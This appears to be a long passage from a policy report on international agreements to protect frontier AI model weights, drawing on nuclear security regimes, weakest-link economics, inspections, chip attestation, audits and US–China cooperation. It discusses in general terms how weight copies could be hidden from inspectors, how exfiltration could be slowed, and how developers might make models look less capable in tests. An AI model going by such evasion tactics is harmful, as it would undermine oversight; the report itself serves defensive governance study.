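The convention still leaves much to the parties. It has no inspectors, and a party can withhold any information whose release would endanger its security. It sets no penalty for a state whose guards are inadequate. The IAEA publishes much more detailed recommendations, which are not binding in themselves, but supplier countries can make them binding. The United States, for example, will not export nuclear material unless the buyer's protection is at least comparable to what they recommend. A country that sells chips or models could impose security conditions on buyers in the same way.

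Nuclear material is easier to regulate than model weights in several ways. Anyone can weigh plutonium, and two kilograms will be as dangerous in ten years as they are now, whereas experts disagree about how to measure a model's abilities. Unlike a copied model, stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, and the police may get it back. The convention also excludes military material, which makes up most of the world's weapons-usable stock. A similar exemption for AI would leave out the copies on governments' own networks.

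### Nuclear plants, chemical sites and hospitals

Three of the American regimes that Mitch and colleagues examined show how much enforcement depends on the number of sites and on what a regulator can take away. A nuclear plant cannot operate without a licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke it. The chemical rules applied only to sites with certain quantities of high-risk chemicals, and officials reviewed each site's security plan. HIPAA, the health privacy law, covers more than a million organisations, far too many for routine visits. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of federal investigators fell by 30 per cent, to 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose.

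For years, the health department relied largely on organisations to assess themselves. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors who had vouched for their own cybersecurity had similar gaps. A security floor for AI would cover so few holders that regulators could oversee each one closely, as they do with nuclear plants.

The electricity industry adopted common standards because one badly run utility can destabilise a whole grid. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, utilities set up voluntary rules, which some never fully followed. Congress did not authorise binding rules until 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. Utilities could recover from these blackouts and learn from them, but an AI agreement might not survive its first theft.

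Mitch and colleagues could not establish which kind of regime works best because they had little public data on how secure the regulated organisations were. They had better evidence on why organisations fail to comply.

### Bargaining towards the weakest

When many states negotiate a floor, they may settle on whatever the least willing will accept. The nuclear amendment's phrase "reasonable and practicable" reads like the result of such bargaining. The same can happen when an industry writes its own rules. A government review of the electricity standards found that they did not fully cover recognised good practice.

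A low floor can still help. In the earlier example of five holders, halving the weak one's risk to 15 per cent cut the chance of any theft in a year from 35.4 to 21.6 per cent. But if the four strong holders relax to the same level, the chance becomes

1 − 0.85⁵ = 55.6 per cent,

which is far worse than having no floor. The agreement starts to do harm once the four strong holders let their own risk rise above about 6.6 per cent each. This could well happen if holders behave as Varian's model predicts. The remedy is a clause that forbids holders to weaken the defences they had when the agreement began. It would cost the strong holders little at first, though they would want some freedom to replace old measures with better ones.

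The number of negotiators also matters. The few governments with closed frontier weights on their territory could agree on a strict floor before inviting others to join, and later members would have to accept it as it stood.

### Requirements that nobody can meet yet

A floor that required SL5 immediately would put every holder of a top-grade model in breach, since even the SL5 Task Force is not aiming for that level before 2028. Governments might then ignore the rule, which would make the rest of the floor less credible.

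The agreement could set deadlines for reaching security levels 3 and 4 (SL3 and SL4) and forbid anyone to run a model that needs more protection than they can provide. Developers would then have a strong commercial reason to improve their security. They would also have a reason to make their models look less capable in tests, so independent testers would have to decide how much protection each model needs. A holder can reach the required level sooner by keeping fewer copies, because it is quicker to secure one site well than ten.

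This will not satisfy a government that thinks its rival is secretly running a top-grade model anyway. Such a government may prefer to keep its own model running behind SL4 defences and accept the risk of theft.

### Old rules and new models

Security rules go out of date quickly. The Department of Homeland Security went more than ten years without reviewing or updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them. The law behind the programme expired in 2023, leaving the agency in charge unable to enforce its rules.

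A treaty is harder to amend than guidance, so the technical details belong in an annex that experts can change. The MIRI draft has a suitable procedure for its limits on computing power. In an urgent case, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately for thirty days, after which the change would lapse unless the Executive Council approved it. For a security floor, the opposite default would be safer, with a stricter rule staying in force until the council voted to remove it. If the floor used compute thresholds, they could also fall automatically each year to match the best estimate of how fast training methods are improving.

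Faster changes would be hard to carry out because secure buildings and chips take years to arrange, and a holder that has just built to one standard will resist another. The annex's software and staffing rules could change often, while holders could get several years' notice of changes to the hardware rules.

### The cost to smaller companies

Strict rules can protect large companies from competition. Many small American firms, especially those with fewer than 50 employees, told researchers that security requirements made it hard to enter defence contracting, and some stayed out. Small health care providers struggled to complete the risk assessments that HIPAA requires. The burden could be much greater at SL5 if Ladish's guess about its cost is right.

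A graded floor spares most small companies the strictest requirements, because they have no model that would put them in the upper grades. A start-up that trains a dangerous model on a small budget would find the floor harder to meet. Its size doesn't justify an exemption, since a thief gains as much from its model as from an equally capable one at a large company. The start-up could rent space at a site that already meets SL4, but many of the best sites belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which may be its competitors.

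## Checking a rival's security without exposing it

A government that accepts a security floor still has to judge whether its rivals are meeting it. Suppose the United States and China both promise to keep their best models behind SL4 defences. Chinese officials would want to know how American laboratories do this. The most convincing answer would be a full account of which machines hold the weights, which staff can reach them, and which weaknesses the last round of testing found. But that account would also help China's intelligence services steal the weights. The same problem would arise if American officials wanted to check Chinese laboratories.

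In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the state that tries to demonstrate compliance the "prover" and the state that examines the evidence the "verifier". For some agreements, they see the main political problem as a trade-off between transparency and security, because the openness that shows compliance also seems to make the prover less safe. The trade-off is especially sharp for model weights, since a verifier that learns too much could steal the weights the agreement protects.

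### What a party would have to show

A party that says its weights are safe is making several claims, and the evidence for each would help a thief in a different way.

| Claim | Evidence that would persuade a rival | What a thief would learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| There are only so many copies | A list of every device and backup that has held the weights | Which devices to go after |
| They are only in certain places | Addresses, floor plans and visits | Where to break in |
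| Only certain people can reach them | Names, duties and vetting records | Whom to bribe or threaten |
| The site can withstand a given attacker | Network diagrams and results of attack tests | Which weaknesses remain |

The first two claims are hard to prove because they are about what doesn't exist. Inspectors can count the copies that a holder shows them, but they could miss one on a disk in a safe. They could identify a copy without reading it by using a cryptographic hash, a short number that is calculated from a file and reveals almost nothing about its contents. Matching hashes would confirm that two sites have the same model. But a cheat could change a copy's hash by slightly altering a single weight, so hashes would help an honest holder keep track of its copies but would not expose a hidden one.

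Some defences lose little when a rival learns about them. In the 1880s the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A hardware limit on outgoing data comes close to meeting that standard. At one megabit per second instead of one gigabit, the two-hour transfer of a terabyte described earlier would take

(8 × 10^12 bits) ÷ (10^6 bits per second) = 8 × 10^6 seconds,

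or about 93 days. The slower line could still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second to customers. A rival could measure the limit where the cable leaves the building and would gain little from knowing it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a similar limit for another purpose, which is to keep a group of chips from joining a large training run elsewhere. One device might do both jobs. It would not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, and a thief who compressed the weights would need less time.

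### Visits by a neutral body

Since 1996, the IAEA has sent experts to review how states guard nuclear material. By 2023, 60 states had hosted 100 of these advisory missions, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*. A government requests a mission and chooses which of five subjects it will cover, including computer security. The agency proposes a team, the government confirms it, and the experts spend about two weeks interviewing officials, reading regulations and visiting sites.

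Even states with nuclear weapons have taken part. Nuclear Engineering International describes an 11-day mission to the United States in which nine experts reviewed the national rules and visited a reactor facility at Sandia National Laboratories. *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016) reports that by late 2016 France and Britain had also hosted missions and China had asked for one. Governments will evidently let foreigners see some of their most sensitive security arrangements if they can choose what to show.

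That choice also means the missions would not reassure a rival. Bayer has joined, led and hosted missions for the Australian government. He writes in *IPPAS Missions* that many team members work as inspectors at home, but on a mission they should take what the host tells them at face value. He contrasts the nuclear security treaties, which have no means of verification, with the safeguards treaties, under which inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

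Other governments learn very little from a mission. The host controls the report, and the public usually gets a press release with the dates and the team leader's name. Nilsson and colleagues found three countries that had published their results on national regulation (the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada), and Australia published its report after removing sensitive details. Missions are also slow. Planning through to the final report can take a year and a half, and the next mission typically follows three or four years later. An AI data centre could have replaced its chips, its software and most of its models by then.

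An AI agreement would need to change almost all of this. A neutral body would have to choose the inspectors and sites, arrive at short notice, and give the other parties a verdict on each site without the reasons. The inspectors would still know the reasons. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see sensitive code live on site and accept temporary limits on contact with their governments, since AI secrets may be out of date within months or a couple of years. This would work less well for security, because a building's layout changes slowly and, under a halt, the weights inside stay valuable for years.

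Inspectors could learn some things more easily from people than from site visits. Scher and Thiergart propose interviewing staff in neutral places, protecting channels for whistleblowers and guaranteeing asylum. They think governments could set these up in under a year. An engineer who had made an undeclared copy could tell inspectors about it, when a tour of the data centre would not reveal it, but someone whose family is still in the country might be too frightened to speak.

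### Attack tests by an agreed third party

Attack tests can uncover weaknesses that a review of documents would miss, but it is hard to find someone suitable to run them. Gekker and colleagues, some of whom sell such tests, concluded that no commercial team can fully imitate the most capable states. They think government teams can do better because they can draw on intelligence about real attackers. But at an American site, American testers would not satisfy China, Chinese testers would learn how to break in, and a neutral country may not have skilled enough testers.

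A head start can make up for some of the skill that testers lack. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving them an insider's passwords, physical access, full knowledge of the system, and a foothold like one a state might gain through an unknown software flaw. A neutral team with those advantages might find in weeks what a foreign service would take years to find. The team could try to steal a decoy file of the same size as the real weights, so the weights themselves would never be at risk.

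Even good tests give limited information about a strong holder. In the earlier example of five holders, the weak one had a 30 per cent chance of a theft each year and the others 2 per cent. Assume, generously, that one test is as demanding as a year of real attacks and that the results are independent. The weak holder would survive a single test 70 per cent of the time but nine in a row only 4 per cent of the time (0.7⁹), so nine failed attacks would be good evidence that a holder is not that weak. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is no more than 2 per cent would take

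ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 149

failed attacks in a row. Nobody is going to run 149 state-grade attacks on one data centre. For an agreement that worries mainly about its weakest member, though, nine may be enough to be useful.

A successful test also produces a list of ways to break in. Gekker and colleagues give example deadlines of two weeks for fixing urgent flaws and four weeks for other serious ones, followed by another test. If rivals heard about a failure immediately, they would know when to attack. The neutral body could tell them about the failure only after the holder had passed the second test, or sooner if the holder missed its deadline.

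### Certificates

In certification, an auditor examines confidential evidence and publishes a verdict. The verdict's reliability depends on what the auditor was allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for safety and security audits of AI companies. The last column gives the paper's estimates from January 2026, and the two later dates depended on large investments beginning soon.

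| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks, with limited inside information | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal documents and staff interviews | Undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or the chip supply | Possibly early 2027 |
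| AAL-4 | Continuous, with surprise inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call only the fourth level "treaty-grade", and they think the United States and China might need it to check each other. At that level, auditors would even take sample chips apart to look for tampering. The third level would catch most cheating, but a government that expected its rival to exploit every opening would not rely on it when the stakes were very high.

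Gekker and colleagues' rough estimate for the top two levels is several million dollars a year, far less than the cost of training a frontier model. The bigger problem is that the most convincing certificate requires auditors who can see everything. An auditing firm that inspected every holder would know all their weaknesses, so a spy there would be more useful than a spy at any single laboratory. Gekker and colleagues recommend assessors with security clearances and limits on what each of them sees. Splitting the work between teams would reduce the damage one spy could do, but it would also make it harder to notice a weakness that spans two teams' areas.

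A certificate also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. With a yearly certificate, which is common in other industries, rivals would not know for most of the year whether the findings still held.

### Signed statements from chips

Chips can provide some evidence of security without inspectors entering the building. Some processors can produce an *attestation*, a signed statement identifying their hardware and the software they are running. A model's owner can then encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine whose attestation meets the owner's requirements.

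*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a design that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026. The customer's machine asks a separate computer, the key broker, for a single-use challenge. The machine's processors sign a reply that ties the challenge to a measurement of the software they have loaded. The broker checks the signature, the certificates behind it, and whether anyone has revoked them. If everything meets the owner's conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only that machine can open. Otherwise, the weights stay unreadable.

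OPAQUE, which proposed the standard, sells this kind of protected computing. The public demonstration does little to test the standard, because it runs the broker and the customer's machine inside one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests cover the logic of the exchange but skip the cryptographic check of the graphics chip. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

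Even on real chips, a signature made with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one, and researchers have documented physical attacks on this kind of hardware. This is a serious weakness in a treaty between states, because a government that hosts the chips can attack them for as long as it likes with the best equipment available. Attestation also covers only the encrypted copy. It can help show that a copy in a foreign data centre runs only where the owner allowed, but the owner may have an unencrypted original elsewhere.

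The parties would also have to trust whoever made the chips. A Chinese verifier would rely on signing keys from American companies, and Scher and Thiergart point out that any firm in the supply chain might have introduced a hidden flaw. Gekker and colleagues describe a possible alternative, a *secure weight module* that would store a model and run it inside a single tamper-resistant case. It would have no operating system and very few permitted commands, so there would be far fewer parts to check than in today's protected chips. They suggest it could support verification between countries. Leading firms estimated that the tamper resistance alone would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the full module is probably several years away.

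### Keeping weights where someone can watch them

An agreement may need to control how people use a model as well as who has it. The MIRI draft avoids this need by assuming that existing models are safe to run. If some are not, the parties have to monitor *inference*, the running of a finished model. Scher and Thiergart, writing for MIRI in 2024, say that strong weight security "may be the only chance to monitor inference".

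They reason that monitoring works only if the monitors know about and can oversee every running copy. Because running a model takes so few chips, one copy in an unknown basement could go unnoticed and make the records from every known site incomplete. If the weights stay in the data centre where the developer trained them, or in a few others, inspectors have a short list of places to watch. They can't get back to that short list once a copy has escaped.

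Scher and Thiergart consider other ways to keep track of inference. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can read them, but today's chips may not be secure enough. They could keep a small, essential part of the model in a monitored building and run the rest anywhere, but a cheater might reproduce the missing part. Governments could restrict nearly all the world's AI chips, which would be much harder than guarding a few sites. These alternatives make "only chance" a little strong, but confinement does look like the most practical option.

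Ordinary company security isn't enough because it is designed for an owner who wants to keep the weights in. Under an agreement, the state that runs the data centre may itself want to sneak a copy out. Scher and Thiergart therefore say that the security must hold against insiders, including the host government, and that other parties must be able to verify it. They suggest that countries work on the security together, and in late 2024 they estimated that confining the weights would take one to five years. A rival that helps design the defences will know a lot about them, so they would have to follow Kerckhoffs's principle and stay secure even when an adversary knows how they work.

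### What a sealed site can hide

The security that keeps thieves out of a data centre also keeps out anyone trying to check whether its owner is breaking the agreement. If a laboratory cuts its network links and stops its staff from talking, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is complying with the security floor or secretly training a forbidden model. The best-protected sites are often military ones, where governments are least likely to admit inspectors. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, even though an army base already has guards and fences.

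*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, tries to combine security with visibility. They expect the great powers to deter one another from racing to dominate through superintelligence, because each could sabotage a rival's project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It depends on each power being able to see and disrupt what the others are doing. They also want states to secure model weights to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors.

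These two aims are compatible if security is good enough to stop a terrorist group but not a great power, which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. They conflict at SL5. A hacker who wants to corrupt a training run has to get into much the same systems as one who wants to copy the weights, so defences that stop theft would probably stop sabotage too. The rival would still have missiles, but it would have less information about whether it had any reason to use them. Staying at SL3 also has a drawback, because the great powers could steal each other's best models and any of them could pass a copy on.

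Inspection could ease this conflict by replacing espionage as the source of information. If a neutral body could confirm what sort of work went on inside a sealed site, other governments would have less reason to treat the seal as a threat. Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about the computing done in data centres, but could after a few years of serious effort. One scheme is to install simple checking devices in each data centre and build a separate centre, verified by both sides, to analyse the sensitive data without revealing it.

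The political obstacles may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry through international agreements. An inspector can test doors, network limits and staff procedures without access to the weights, but finding out what a model is for, or how its developer trained it, is much more likely to require the access that China refuses.

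### When the thief has signed the agreement

The states best able to steal a frontier model are also those whose signatures matter most, so an agreement could ask them to promise not to steal one. The United States and China made a narrower promise on 25 September 2015. According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The pledge had no inspectors or penalties, but the two governments also set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue that was to meet twice a year.

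At first it seemed to work. In June 2016 Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word. The main evidence was *Redline Drawn* (2016), in which the American security company FireEye studied 72 groups it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. Since early 2013 these groups had broken into 262 networks, 182 of them in the United States, according to The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016). FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) noted that the monthly count of compromised networks fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

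The timing does not fit the pledge well. FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. Lawfare observed that the count was already below ten a month by the autumn of 2015, so the pledge could explain little of the fall. After the pledge, thirteen groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, including semiconductor firms.

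FireEye offered several other explanations. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control, and his campaign against corruption discouraged officers from using state equipment for private jobs. Security companies had begun publicly naming Chinese units. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with commercial espionage, and in 2015 Washington threatened sanctions. John Carlin, who had overseen the department's work against economic espionage, pointed to those charges in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. The sanctions threat came just before the summit and may have helped produce the pledge, so their effects are hard to separate.

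Some of the fall in break-ins may not have been real. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, mostly among its own customers, and fewer but more careful hackers would have produced the same graph. One of its analysts told FCW that China was probably rethinking how to use cyber espionage rather than "packing up and going home."

The apparent success did not last. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men with hacking dozens of companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the activity violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the accusation.

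Unlike a security floor, a promise not to steal doesn't require anyone to reveal their defences. Each party can look for intruders on its own networks and complain about what it finds. But this catches only clumsy thieves, and one undetected theft of a frontier model could do more damage than years of the break-ins that FireEye counted. The 2015 wording also covers only theft meant to help companies, so a government could steal a model for its army or intelligence services without breaking the promise. A new pledge would have to cover theft for any purpose, which neither government accepted in 2015, and the two sides would have to agree on whether distillation counts as theft.

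## Helping weaker parties protect their models

A strong party can sometimes protect itself better by paying for a weaker party's security than by improving its own. In the earlier example of states A and B, B's low effort left both with a 30 per cent chance of failure, although A valued the agreement at 50 times its unit cost of security. A could have offered to pay part of B's bill. To bring B to the jointly best level of 3.75 per cent, A would have to cover seven-eighths of B's security costs. With c as the cost of one unit of effort, A would gain

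(0.30 − 0.0375) × 50c ≈ 13.1c

from the lower risk. It would spend 2.1c on matching B's new level and 2.9c on the subsidy, which leaves it about 8.2c better off. B would gain too, by about 1.7c.

### Why an agreement may need side payments

*Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) models whether states would reach such a bargain by themselves. Each state first decides whether to join a coalition. The members then choose the levels of effort that maximize their total benefit, while each outsider maximizes its own. A coalition is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

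If all the states are alike, they already want the same level of effort and don't need an agreement. If they differ and don't pay one another, no coalition that improves on acting alone is stable. Such a coalition has to include the least willing state, which must do more than it wants and would be better off outside. If members can pay one another, at least one stable coalition raises the level of effort and leaves every state better off.

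In one of the paper's examples, four states have stakes of 4, 5, 5 and 10 in the outcome. A state with stake b gets

b(10Q − Q²/2) − q²/2,

where q is its own effort and Q is the lowest effort among the four. The table works out what each state would do alone, and what it gains or loses by staying in a four-member coalition instead of leaving.

| Stake | Effort it would choose alone | Gain from staying, before payments |
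|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.00 | −0.82 |
| 5 | 8.33 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 8.33 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 9.09 | +2.54 |

Without an agreement, every state gets 8.00. The four-member coalition would choose 8.57, but three members would rather leave. The state with the largest stake can compensate the other three for their losses and still gain about 1.4. If that state doesn't join, the other three cannot form a stable coalition even with payments, because none of them gains enough to compensate the rest.

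Caparrós and Finus found that coalitions are easiest to sustain when one state cares much more than the others and the rest care only slightly less than average. A single state that cares very little makes a coalition harder to sustain because it needs so much compensation. But cooperation is also most valuable in that case, since everyone would otherwise be limited to that state's level. In their model, each state's stake and costs are known, whereas real governments would have to guess at them and would have reasons to mislead one another.

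Payments can be cash or direct help. When a public good depends on total effort, a small gift of cash usually changes nothing, because the donor contributes less and the recipient contributes more. The economist Simon Vicary extended Hirshleifer's analysis to gifts in 1990. Under the weakest-link rule, a gift can raise the lowest contribution, and it may also leave the donor better off if the two sides value the good differently enough. But a recipient may spend cash on something else, so a donor might prefer to send guards or equipment. Caparrós and Finus note that direct help in effect turns the weakest-link problem into one of total effort, so the recipient can do less and let the donor fill the gap.

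An experiment by Jordi Brandts and David Cooper, published in 2006, suggests that support does not have to be permanent. Groups of four played a game like the one in Texas until most groups were making little effort. The experimenters then increased the reward for raising the lowest effort in a group. Effort rose, and a small increase in the reward worked about as well as a large one. When the experimenters cut the reward again, effort changed little. But the experimenters provided the money, so no player had to pay for a rival's improvement.

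### American help for Russia's nuclear sites

The largest programme of this kind began as the Soviet Union was breaking up, with roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. In November 1991 the US Congress passed a bill from Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on helping to move, guard and destroy those weapons. The senators argued that this was in America's own interest, because a warhead that went missing from a Russian depot could end up in an American city.

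Part of the work was to reduce the number of sites to guard. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had inherited strategic warheads, and by November 1996 they had sent them to Russia. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan to Tennessee. Storing model weights at fewer sites would have a similar benefit, though the old site might keep a copy.

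The US Department of Energy worked to secure nuclear material in Russia and other countries. Its teams usually started with quick repairs, such as bricking up windows and strengthening doors, and later added cameras, alarms, radiation detectors and computerised inventories. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the department had spent about $1.3 billion on this work. By then the department counted 175 buildings as secured. Together with the Pentagon, it had improved security at 62 of the 97 Russian warhead sites they planned to reach by the end of 2008.

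Those totals overstated the programme's progress, because the department counted a building as soon as it had received the quick repairs. Russia also refused to let Americans into the plants where it assembled and dismantled warheads, so the programme could not reach some of the most sensitive material. And equipment does not help if people don't use it. On an earlier visit, reported in 2001, GAO's auditors had found the gate of one nuclear storage site open and unattended.

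The cooperation ended for political reasons. Russia let the main agreement lapse in June 2013, and the two governments replaced it with a narrower one. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and that December its officials told the Americans they would accept no more help at most sites. The United States had by then been paying for upgrades for more than twenty years, and the fences and cameras stayed in place. Defences for model weights would not last as well without support, because software needs new patches every few weeks.

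Russia in the 1990s was also short of money, but a lack of money rarely stops a careless AI company from improving its security. A company like Fireworks AI, the host that suffered two breaches in October 2026, can buy its own cameras but not intelligence about which foreign agency is targeting it, and it may need a government's help to vet its staff properly.

### Why some rivals got help and others did not

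Even during the Cold War, the United States shared a nuclear safety device with the Soviet Union: the *permissive action link*, a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from setting off a weapon. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear about them, since an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) adds that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away anything important about the weapons.

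In a 2024 article, "Keep your enemies safer", the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared this case with later American dealings with Russia, China and Pakistan. His explanation is based on how complicated the technology is. A government can share a simple idea in a speech, but complex systems depend on practical knowledge that is hard to write down, so experts from both countries have to work together closely. They need enough trust and experience to do this without revealing secrets about the weapons themselves.

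Experts had that experience in Russia. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, and some of the same laboratories later worked together on securing nuclear material. Contacts with China's weapons laboratories started later and were more limited. Chinese experts showed interest in the locks during the 1990s, but the United States did not share them. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges between the laboratories stopped.

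The United States helped Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons but did not give it locks for them. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million on equipment and training to protect the arsenal, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and fencing. Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden off switch, and they would not show the Americans where much of the equipment went. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American officials worried that safer weapons might encourage Pakistan to keep them closer to readiness, which could increase the overall danger.

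RAND concludes that American and Chinese AI experts should start meeting well before their governments need anything from them, even if they only compare incident reports or risk procedures. This seems sensible, but four cases are too few to separate the effect of earlier contact from that of politics. Russia in the 1990s, for example, had both earlier contact and unusually friendly relations.

Later US cooperation with China shows that such help depends on political relations. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, with laboratories and training facilities. Stanford also ran its own programme with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes that programme as partly an effort to improve security against terrorists. A decade after the centre opened, the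 Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reports that rivalry has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, but their governments did not take part.

### What could be shared to protect weights

Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers for a state that works with a rival on AI safety. The work might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in a shared system. Help with weight security creates the last two dangers most directly. The table applies these dangers to five kinds of help, and its last two columns are judgements.

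| Kind of help | Main risk to the giver | To an ally | To a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standards | Showing attackers what to expect | Yes | Yes |
| Threat warnings | Exposing how it learned of the threat | Routinely | If the thief threatens both |
| Vetting methods | Teaching spies how to pass | Yes | General principles only |
| Secure hardware | Revealing weaknesses in its own | Yes | Only designs that both can inspect |
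| Experts on loan | Losing what they know about its own sites | Yes | No |

Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols one of the safer areas for cooperation, because such protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows. For weights, they suggest joint research on encrypting very large models, ways for outsiders to check a site's security without seeing the weights, and common specifications for the tamper-resistant devices that hold encryption keys. Countries have long agreed on encryption standards through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) while keeping their own systems secret. American companies may also have a legal route to such talks, because the Biden administration created exemptions allowing them to work with Chinese organisations on standards, according to Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on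 AI Risks and Governance*.

Publishing a standard is easy but may not add much. A Chinese laboratory can already read RAND's list of 38 ways to steal a model and the SL5 Task Force's draft. Someone at the laboratory still has to decide that the defences are worth the money and inconvenience.

A warning about a particular attack is more useful. In December 2017 Vladimir Putin thanked Donald Trump for a CIA tip that had helped Russia stop a bombing in St Petersburg. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia of a possible attack on a concert or similar gathering near Moscow. Putin dismissed the public warnings as blackmail, and days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall. A warning between rivals works only if the recipient believes it. When the danger is a flaw in widely used software, the country giving the warning can avoid this problem by telling the software's maker,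 who will fix it for every customer, including the rival.

Allies can go much further, and several have begun to. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes agreed to share information and exchange staff (US Department of Commerce, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*). Both have since worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses in the companies' systems. Britain's AI Security Institute credits this partly to the companies' willingness to show it private tools and details of their safeguards. In September 2026 the two countries' defence ministries set up an AI partnership that will work partly on protecting critical infrastructure (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026). In October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that covers information about frontier risks, possible staff exchanges and technical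 standards (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

Most of this cooperation concerns what models can do and how people might misuse them, and protecting weights would be a natural addition. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help, so there is already a network to build on. But the British institute relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models because it can't compel them to provide it. An institute in that position can advise a careless laboratory but can't make it follow the advice.

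Even close allies need common rules for vetting. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union during the Second World War. The Americans had relied on Britain to vet him. After his conviction in 1950, they pressed Britain to investigate people in sensitive posts more thoroughly, and Britain introduced positive vetting. Engineers lent between AI laboratories in different countries would create the same problem, since each country would rely on the other's background checks.

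The strongest parties can also offer only limited help. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* warns that it could take years before companies even have the option of defending some weights against states, because it is hard to protect a model used by huge numbers of untrusted people. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants American agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Until someone has developed and tested such guidelines, a stronger party could help a weaker one reach about SL3 but could not give it a working design for SL5.

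### What the helper could lose

A government that secures a rival's laboratories may shut out its own spies. This matters a great deal if it relies on spying to check whether the rival is keeping the agreement. Suppose American intelligence can read a Chinese laboratory's internal messages through a flaw in its network. Telling the laboratory about the flaw would protect its weights from criminals, but Washington would no longer know what the laboratory was training. Inspections could replace some of that information if the rival accepted them first. Allies spy on one another too, but they have other ways to learn what they need to know.

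Help can also reveal the helper's methods. An American engineer who explains how to protect a data centre from state attackers also tells the listener a lot about how American data centres work. If the listener is an ally, the main danger is that the information leaks further, as it did through Fuchs, whereas a rival is already the party most likely to use it.

The recipient also has reasons to distrust the security technology it is offered. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, and the company denied that they did. China would be unlikely to protect its best models with sealed American hardware, however good it was. An open design that each country could inspect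 and manufacture for itself would be easier to accept, though few countries can make advanced chips.

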